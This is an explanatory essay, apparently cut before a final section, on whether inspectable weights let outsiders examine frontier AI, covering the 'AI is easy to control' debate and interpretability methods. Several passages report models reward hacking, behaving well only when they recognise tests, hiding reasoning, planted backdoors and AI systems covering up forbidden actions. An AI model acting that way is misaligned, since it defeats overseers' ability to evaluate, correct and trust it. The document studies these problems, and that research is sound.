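# Do inspectable model weights make frontier AI visible to outsiders?

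## Weights, activations and who counts as an outsider

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Programmers write the outline of the program by hand, but nearly everything it can do depends on its weights (also called parameters), a very long list of numbers. An automatic process called training adjusts these numbers until the program predicts text well. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

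A company that has trained a model can publish the weights, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Or it can keep the weights closed, on its own servers, and let outsiders use the model through a chat product or an API, which lets a customer's software send text and get text back. The makers of the strongest models mostly keep their weights closed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship in November 2026. According to a Chinese-language news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), the model then stood first among models with published weights and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents, so the twelve entries above it were all closed.

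The weights, together with a short program that runs them, determine everything the trained network computes. That does not settle whether a frontier model is visible to anyone outside the company that trained it, and we need to define the terms carefully before asking that question.

### One prompt through a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The model completed it with "Austin".

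The program first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token's vector in a table and adds some information about the token's place in the sentence. A vector is an ordered list of numbers that stands for the token. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page where anyone can watch these steps in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The vectors in a current model are long. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for K3.1 Pro's predecessor, gives a length of 7,168 numbers.

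The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 93 of them in Kimi K3. Each layer does two jobs. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from "capital" and "Dallas". A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Both consist mostly of multiplying vectors by blocks of weights, and in the standard design each adds its result to the running vector. If h stands for that vector and the subscript for the layer, the rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is:

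hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention update)ₗ + (feed-forward update)ₗ

After the last layer, the program multiplies the final vector by one more block of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 160,000 tokens in Kimi K3. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The program picks a token, here "Austin", appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. Because the updates are added together, one can split the score for "Austin" into the direct contribution of each component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

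All the intermediate numbers in this process are activations, and they are specific to one input. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the activations but not the weights. Lindsey and colleagues found a pattern of activations in the Dallas run that corresponded to Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt. When they suppressed it and put in the pattern for California, taken from the Oakland run, the model produced "Sacramento". They had located both patterns using a simplified substitute for the model, but they made the swap in Claude itself. They did the work at Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights closed, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on that model without its permission.

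Training also requires gradients, which measure how fast the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose a training text continues with "Austin" and the model has given that token a probability of 0.6. The training software converts this probability into an error score, commonly its negative logarithm (about 0.51 here), and calculates the gradient of that score for every weight. If a weight's gradient is 0.2, raising the weight would increase the error, so training lowers it by the gradient times a small step size. With a step size of 0.001, the weight falls by 0.0002. The process then repeats with the next batch of text. Gradients are also useful to an examiner, because the same calculation can show which changes to a prompt would do most to bring out a particular output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024)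 lists several kinds of test that an auditor cannot run without gradients.

Weights keep changing during training, so engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by putting Kimi K3 through a further and much larger round of training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It has published both checkpoints, so a researcher can feed the Dallas sentence to each and compare what happens inside. Customers of a closed model can't do this, and may not learn that the checkpoint behind a product's name has changed. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them.

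### How much there is to read

SiliconANGLE (2026) put Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, at one trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill two terabytes, which fits on a disk the size of a paperback, but reading them at one per second would take roughly 31,700 years. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 5.6 terabytes and would take nearly 89,000 years to read. Storing each weight in four bits shrinks the file to about 1.4 terabytes, but as 问舟 points out, a single machine with a consumer graphics card still has almost no chance of running it. Anyone may download the model, but only people with access to powerful hardware can do much with it.

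Kimi K3 also produces a large number of activations. One copy of the running vector after each of its 93 layers comes to about 667,000 numbers per token. The model accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and at that length the total reaches some 700 billion, not counting anything computed inside the layers. Kimi K3 divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses 16 of 896 at a time, so any one token involves only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, or under 4%. A data centre could store and search all these numbers, but there are too many for people to read, so any examination of a model from the inside requires other software.

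### A firm's papers and a model's computation

People outside a company learn about it from what other people wrote or said. An inspector reads ledgers, minutes and emails, and interviews the staff. People sometimes write those documents with an inspector in mind. If two managers made a decision over lunch, there may be no record of it, and nobody can rerun the conversation.

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the researcher Chris Olah, explains why his work on artificial neural networks is much easier than a neuroscientist's. These networks consist of small units called neurons, whose outputs make up the activations. Olah can record every neuron while the network processes as many inputs as he likes. If the recording lacks something, he can run the network again and record the same neurons, which have not changed. He can also see every connection and its strength, and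 a colleague at another institution can study the identical network. Olah concludes that researchers have, in principle, everything they need to reason through what a network does. Others have used such facts to argue more generally that neural networks are open to inspection. Researchers can't inspect a company, or the people in it, in this way.

But the replay requires the right checkpoint and the complete input, including any system prompt, which is the instructions that an operator places before the user's message and often does not show. Programs usually pick each token partly at random, so the replay also requires the same random draws, and small rounding differences between machines can change the result. With a closed model, the developer has the checkpoint, the complete input and the random draws, while an outsider has only the reply and perhaps a copy of the question.

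Even a perfect replay would reproduce only the network's arithmetic. Outsiders also want to know why the company chose its training data, what its own tests found before release, and whether a manager overruled the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from software, hardware and governance together, so assessing the model alone can mislead. To learn about an AI developer's governance, outsiders have to rely on documents and testimony, as they do with any other firm.

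### Five kinds of outsider

"Outsider" covers people in very different positions. The largest group is the public, which includes users, journalists, and the businesses, insurers and investors that depend on a model they did not help build. They see a product's replies and whatever the developer publishes, chiefly the system card, a report that accompanies a new model. System cards vary a good deal. Brundage and colleagues found that some mention outside testers only in general terms and omit how they tested.

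Independent researchers start with the same material and bring more skill to it. If a developer has published the weights, they can open the file, record activations, compute gradients and train the model further. If not, they work through the API under the company's terms of use. They have signed no contract about their findings, so they are freer than most to publish. However, Brundage and colleagues think these researchers' legal position is uncertain enough to recommend "safe harbors", which would protect research done in good faith.

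Contracted evaluators test a model by agreement with its developer. Some are non-profit groups such as METR, which has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies, but they also belong in this group when they test models before release, because they have done that work through voluntary arrangements. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most evaluators could only send inputs and read outputs, which specialists call black-box access. A few government tests had broader access, for instance to internal documents. White-box access, which includes the weights, activations and gradients, remained very rare.

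Unlike all of these, a regulator may have legal authority, but it does not necessarily examine the model itself. Casper and colleagues show that AI rules tend to rely on audits carried out by others or on results the developer provides. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain models to share their test results with the federal government, but test results do not let the government inspect the weights.

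Courts see the evidence that the parties submit. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and Casper and colleagues cite European liability rules under which a claimant may obtain it. A dispute may well depend on a single conversation. In that case the checkpoint is of little use without the logs, because nobody can rerun the model's computation without the original input.

### Five questions about a view

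Mediation here means how much an outsider's view of something depends on choices made by the party being observed. Five questions help to judge it. They are only meant for comparing these outsiders with one another, and AI developers with other firms, and do not come from a published framework.

1. Who decides what the outsider sees?
2. Can anyone compel access?
3. Can the outsider check that the material is genuine and complete?
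4. Can the outsider understand it?
5. Who decides what the outsider may publish?

Voluntary and compulsory disclosure differ in practice, though they are easily confused. A developer may give an evaluator extensive access and withdraw it the following month. A regulator may never use its right to demand information, or may use it but let the company choose which documents to provide.

An evaluator who sends prompts to an API generally cannot tell from the replies which checkpoint produced them. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception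 by the company.

Understanding a model depends less on the developer's goodwill than access to the weights does. A company could hand over two terabytes of weights in good faith, and the recipient might learn little from them. The developer still has some influence over how well outsiders understand the model, since its staff know how they built it and can decide how much to explain.

Publication matters because most people will only learn about a model from other people's reports. Evaluators usually get non-public access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Someone reading a favourable assessment may therefore be unable to tell whether an unfavourable one exists.

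The answers may conflict. A researcher who runs K3.1 Pro on a rented cluster can choose which activations to record and describe them without anyone's approval, but may not be able to explain what they mean. An evaluator under contract to a closed developer might get a clear explanation from the engineers who built the model but have no way to test whether it is true.

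## The argument that neural networks are open to inspection

In 2023, facts like those in Olah's essay became the basis of an argument that AI will be easy to control. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, first made it in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research. Later that year, she and Quintin Pope of Oregon State University extended the argument in *AI Is Easy to Control*. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope had already won a $50,000 prize that September for an essay disputing a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and diverges from human values.

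Both essays are about alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. Belrose and Pope think this is easier with a neural network than with a person, because a network is a "white box". The term suggests that somebody can see inside a frontier model, but the essays don't address whether the public can.

### The white box argument

As a series of premises, the argument is roughly this:

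1. Human and animal brains are black boxes. Nobody can observe most of what happens inside one or adjust it directly.
2. A neural network is a computer program, and "we" can read and rewrite every part of it.
3. People can analyse and change computer programs however they like, at almost no cost.
4. Because a network is differentiable, an algorithm can calculate how to change every weight so as to improve the network's behaviour by any measure its trainers choose.
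5. This calculation covers the whole network, so a network cannot easily hide a harmful plan from it.
6. Researchers can run experiments on a network that they could never run on a person.

Conclusion: AI systems, even superhuman ones, will be much easier to control than people are.

Like Olah, Belrose contrasts networks with brains, noting that electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of a person's 86 billion neurons. She argues that if scientists could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could calculate the exact changes that would produce a desired behaviour. Parents have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments, which mostly work, though children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.

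In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes Pope and Belrose as saying that researchers can test many interventions on an AI in simulated settings. They can reset its memory each time, so that it can't adapt to the experimenters and every run is reproducible. Psychologists can't do this with their subjects.

### Why differentiability matters

The argument depends mostly on its premise about differentiability. A function is differentiable if a very small change to any of its inputs produces a nearly proportional change in its output. A network's error is a differentiable function of its weights, so training software can calculate gradients.

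Take a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. If x is 2, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, the output is 3. Suppose the right answer is 4 and the error is the square of the difference, which is 1. Calculus gives the gradient for each weight:

gradient for w₁ = 2 × (3 − 4) × w₂ × x = −2

gradient for w₂ = 2 × (3 − 4) × w₁ × x = −12

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ rises to 3.02 and w₂ to 0.62. The output is now about 3.74, and the error has fallen from 1 to about 0.07, without anyone needing to know what either weight represents.

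Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight in a large network would affect the error. It works backwards from the error and reuses at each layer what it has already calculated for the layer above. Without it, an engineer could change one weight at a time and rerun the model to measure the effect, but for K3.1 Pro that would take 2.8 trillion runs for a single training step. Most other programs have no such shortcut. If someone flips one bit of a word processor, it may crash or carry on as before, and neither result shows which bit to flip next.

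Belrose argues from this that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, the calculation would include the parts of the network responsible for the plan, and training would almost surely weaken them because the plan would not improve the AI's scores. As a natural precedent, she cites the brain's reward system, which adjusts neural circuits directly, using simple rules, and reliably gives people empathy and parental instincts. In AI training, humans take the place of the reward system. In the second essay, she and Pope add that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

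Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, rejects the claim about hidden plans. He argues that an AI with some unrelated goal would still try to score well if it understood that it was in training. Training would then make it better at scoring without changing its goal, and nobody knows how to write a measure of error that penalises having a plan for later. In a comment under Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks agreed that white-box access is a real advantage, but he worried that human evaluators may prefer answers that look good to answers that are good, in which case training could teach a model to deceive them. Neither Samin nor Marks disputes that gradients show how to raise a score, but someone still has to find out whether the score measures the right thing.

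### Having the weights and understanding them

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to the second essay after skimming it. He saw a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what happens inside it. Having the weights gave him some hope, but he lost it because interpretability research was moving slowly.

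Pope answered that Soares had misread them. He wrote that the white box claim was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. His point was that people who can use gradients have better control over a system than people who can't, even if they have no idea how it works inside. That is a fair defence of the original argument, but if people can train a network without understanding it, their success in training it is no evidence that anyone could inspect it and learn what it does.

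Pope's short reply did not address Soares's second objection, which was about timing. Soares expects researchers to understand neural networks eventually, because networks are much easier to study than brains. But he thinks researchers would first learn how to make AI more capable, for instance by noticing where a network does the same work twice. That understanding would then come too late to make the most powerful systems safe, unless people stopped improving them in the meantime. In the three years since 2023, models have become far more capable, but for whatever reason, researchers can still explain only part of what a frontier model computes.

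Another critic compared a trained model to a compiled program. Compiling translates source code into machine instructions and usually strips out the names and comments that explain the code. An engineer given a one-terabyte compiled program with no documentation could look at every bit and follow the program step by step, but would probably still call it closer to a black box than a white one, and would certainly expect analysing it to take work. Weights are worse in one respect, because they come from training and nobody wrote them, whereas somebody once wrote and understood the program's source code.

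Belrose replied that running a gradient-based optimiser takes almost no effort, and she thought this was enough for adequate alignment, with interpretability as a bonus. She accepted that analysing a network takes effort, but far less than opening a skull. She also thought the comparison left out differentiability. Given a trillion weights, she could train the network further to do many new things, whereas someone with a terabyte of compiled code would first have to disassemble it.

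The critic replied that being able to shape a thing has little to do with being able to understand it. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside is easy to adjust, but nobody can see how it works. The owner of an old thermostat with a broken dial can't adjust it, but can learn in half a minute that a strip made of two metals bends as it warms and trips a switch.

Byrnes, who had argued with Belrose about the term a couple of months earlier, wanted everyone to stop using "black box" and "white box" and agree on two facts instead. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana", whereas aircraft designers could explain an odd tilt in their plane much faster. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it,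 which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes thought neither fact alone was enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

"Decades" now looks too long for the easiest cases. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, expected researchers to have good tools for such questions in less than ten years. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues could explain a good part of why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", but they picked a short factual prompt and worked at the company that owned the model.

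Byrnes also objected that the argument covers only AI trained the way current language models are. A future system might keep learning while it works, as people do, so its weights would change whenever it read something new. The results of earlier experiments might then no longer hold. Belrose replied under his post that researchers could let the system learn during the experiments too, and that her argument applies wherever developers use white-box optimisation. That may be enough for controlling the system, but an inspector would still have to find out how much it had changed since the last inspection.

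### What "white box" can mean

Much of this disagreement is about what "open to inspection" means. It can mean that someone can read all the numbers in a system, change them to get the behaviour they want, or understand what they do. The examples from the debate show that a system can easily have one of these properties without another.

| | Can someone read its parts? | Can someone change its behaviour to order? | Can someone explain how it works? |
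|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed box with knobs | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat with a broken dial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Living human brain | A tiny fraction | Crudely | In part |
| Undocumented compiled program | Yes | With a lot of work | With a lot of work |
| Neural network, for whoever holds the weights | Yes | Yes, using gradients | In part |
| Closed neural network, for an API customer | No | Only through prompts | Only by guessing from its replies |

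Belrose and Pope make a good case that whoever holds the weights can read and change them. Nobody in the debate seriously disputes that, although Samin doubts that this access gives control over what a very capable AI thinks about. Belrose and Pope's case that the holder can also understand the weights is much weaker, and Pope says they never meant to argue this.

More access to a network does not guarantee a better understanding of it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that even someone with a complete copy of a network may have no practical way to tell whether its maker planted a hidden flaw in it. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and, where the examiner has the full weights, covers only simple networks. Some flaws are easier to find in practice. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*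 (2026) describes a way to read certain secret trigger phrases directly from a language model's weights, though an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and others showed that a defender can sometimes remove a planted flaw without detecting it.

### Who "we" are

Belrose writes that "we" have full access to a network's internals. Her example of an already well-aligned model was GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept closed. Neither she nor Pope worked at OpenAI, so neither could read or change those weights. This hardly mattered for their purposes. If the question is whether humans can control AI, it may be enough that OpenAI's engineers can, and "we" can refer to them.

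This evidence shows that whoever holds the weights can read and change them, and with a closed model that is the developer. Any conclusion about outsiders needs a further premise. For example, outsiders might hold the weights too, which is true only of models with published weights. A court or regulator might be able to force the developer to give them access. Or the developer might describe what it finds, and outsiders might have some way to check the description. None of these premises follows from the mathematics of neural networks, because they are claims about companies, contracts and laws.

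In her reply to Byrnes, Belrose contrasted white-box optimisation with prompt engineering, which means steering a model through the wording of its prompts. Customers of a closed model can do little else, so by her classification they are using a black-box method. She added that even with prompts alone, people would be better placed than they are with humans, because they can run many controlled experiments. But a customer's experiments are only partly controlled if the company can replace the version of the model between them.

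The ease of changing a network is also a problem for outsiders. A developer can cheaply retrain its model after an inspection and put the new version into service, while a researcher who alters a downloaded copy does not change the copy the public uses.

Pope anticipated part of this in the same 2023 debate about an AI pause, when he argued that AI's controllability and the cost of developing it would together tend to concentrate power in large, rich organisations. On that view, every improvement in a developer's ability to read and shape its own model widens the developer's advantage over people who have only API access.

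## What interpretability can read from a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Their methods all need the model's activations, so outsiders can use them only if the weights are published or the developer gives permission.

### Linear probes

The simplest method answers one question that a researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose she wants to know whether a model's activations reveal that a user is asking for help with something harmful. She collects a few thousand prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the running vector h from one layer. She then trains a probe, which consists of a list of weights w, as long as h, and a single number b. The probe turns any new h into a probability:

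p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and exp means e raised to a power. If h had only two entries, say (2, −1), and w were (1.5, 0.5) and b were −0.5, then w·h + b would be 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probe would give a probability of 0.88 that the prompt is harmful.

A probe needs so little computation that a company can run it while the model is working. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Goodfire says its probes can detect this behaviour in real time.

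Probes detect only what someone thought to label, and they can learn the wrong thing. If the harmful prompts in the training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the probe may measure length instead. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the vector, not that the model uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find things nobody has labelled, a researcher might try looking at each neuron and noting which texts activate it. The trouble is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and gets away with it because most concepts are absent from any given text. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

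cats = (1, 0)

taxes = (−0.5, 0.87)

rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value changes whenever any of the three comes up, so on its own it tells the researcher little.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the directions. It takes in a vector h and produces a much longer list of numbers f, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Its encoder calculates the features, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them. In the standard early design, training minimises a loss with two terms:

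encoder: f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

decoder: ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

W₁ and W₂ are blocks of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

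In the example, the encoder and decoder can use the three directions, with b₁ and b₂ at zero. If a text is only about cats, h is (1, 0) and the encoder's three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds h exactly. If the text is about cats and taxes, h is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right concepts but at half their true strength, so the decoder returns a vector half as long as h.

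The features have no labels, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. There may also be no feature for what an examiner is looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the gaps in these feature dictionaries are unpredictable.

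In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simple probes on practical tasks. The team reported negative results for SAEs and deprioritised research on them (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which appears in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*). If an examiner already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe takes fewer resources and an SAE may add nothing.

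More recent work questions whether researchers need the dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) went back to single neurons in models with published weights, choosing them by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, with no extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Goodfire has reached a similar view. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, the same type as Kimi K3, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If most neurons do one job at a time, models may be easier to read than the example of cats and taxes implies. But testingthewaters, who writes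 under a pseudonym, regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether these techniques work on closed models whose designs are secret.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how a model got from the prompt to its answer. Tracing the steps is difficult because each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Following one feature through a feed-forward step can therefore produce a circuit too large to read.

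*Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, gets round this by replacing the feed-forward steps with something simpler. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the influences that led to one particular output. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder that imitates what the feed-forward steps do but works through sparse features.
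2. Run the prompt through the model and its substitute, and record whatever the substitute gets wrong as "error nodes".
3. Calculate how much each active feature, error node and input token directly adds to every later feature and to the score of each likely answer.
4. Discard the weak links, then group and name the features that remain.
5. Change some of those features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

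Once the researcher holds the model's attention pattern fixed, each link is a simple multiplication. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a later feature, it adds 1.2 to the later feature. In the Dallas example, such links ran from the Texas features to those that raised the score of "Austin".

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas prompt got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the cases it published were successes. Error nodes in the graph stand for computation that remains unexplained. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

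The method has since worked on a larger model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out an answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed the "ends in 92" feature that came from the tool. From the output alone, the model could have seemed to be lying about what the tool had returned.

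A convincing explanation of a model's internals can be false. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" that seemed to track human emotions, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. A reader who sees only the explanation can't tell whether anyone did this.

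### Steering

Researchers can also change activations while the model is running and observe what happens. To steer a model towards or away from a concept, they need a direction v for it, often the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. They then add some of v to the running vector:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and α sets the size of the push relative to h. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

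Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. They traced the drop to a refusal feature that kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Steering against that single feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model could evidently still find most of the answers. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

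Steering has also corrected a misleading safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This only partly removed the effect of test recognition, so the rate outside tests may have been higher still. An outsider with only API access could not have made this correction.

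Steering results are often messier than that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to steer Claude Opus 4.6 to end a rhyming couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and succeeded about half the time. One attempt ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steer a model about as well as directions that researchers have to train, so steering is becoming less work, even if it isn't becoming much more precise.

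### Activations in words

Two methods from 2026 produce words directly. The first, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a slight change in each number of an earlier vector would change each number of a later one. Averaging these measurements over many positions gives one fixed conversion per layer, which turns an intermediate vector into a list of tokens. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the lens revealed a small "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words and uses for multi-step reasoning, while more automatic processing takes place outside it. The second, an improved version of the lens presented in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), discards groups of activations whose measurements are too noisy and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

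The second method, the natural language autoencoder, produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this easier, so both copies work to reduce the same error:

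error = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

To measure success, the researchers compare this error with the error they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error ÷ error from guessing the average)

The text descriptions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so they missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations.

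This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, concedes that nobody can check the descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The verbalizer is also biased from the start, because before the main training the researchers teach it to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which they have asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read a text. They acknowledge that this prompt is leading.

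Even so, the descriptions have led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found foreign prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

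They then looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic met this standard, and both were conversations about designing tests. The share of counted replies was above 5% on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The percentages are useful only for comparison. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, probably because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage.

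The verbalizer also produces false details. Given a text about Korean history, it referred to a specific chronicle that does not appear in the text. Such errors are common, and further training did not make them less frequent. Claims about the general theme are more reliable, as are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. But researchers can test these rules of thumb only on claims about the text, which they can check against the text itself. They can only assume that the same rules hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

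Computation is another limit. Each token's description runs to about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a million-token input to Kimi K3, the descriptions would total about 500 million tokens and cover only one of its 93 layers. The choice of layer also matters. In one experiment, a verbalizer trained near the middle of a model detected the model's hidden motive, but one trained two thirds of the way up did not.

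### Complete explanations or useful tools

Interpretability researchers once had a more ambitious goal. An influential early paper, quoted by testingthewaters, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The researchers who wrote it hoped this would explain known safety problems and perhaps help anticipate problems in models not yet built.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse engineering for what Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing specific safety problems and measuring whether a method helps with them. They judged that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models working as agents over long stretches of reasoning.

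Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

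Partial tools are well worth having if the aim is to catch problems. A probe that detects most reward hacking is valuable even if nobody can explain the rest of the network, and no one has come close to fully explaining a frontier model. But these tools can't show that a model has no problems. If a probe flags nothing, the model may be behaving well, or it may be misbehaving in a way that the probe's training examples did not include. Ruling out a hidden motive would take something much closer to a complete explanation of the model.

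The lack of a complete, readable description of a model matters more to outsiders than to developers. Outsiders could check such a description by using it to predict the model's behaviour and then testing the predictions, even through an API. A partial tool has to run on the model's activations, so people without access to them must rely on reports from those who have it. As models write down less of their reasoning, people who can read only the text will also learn less from it.

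### From the developer's tools to a system card

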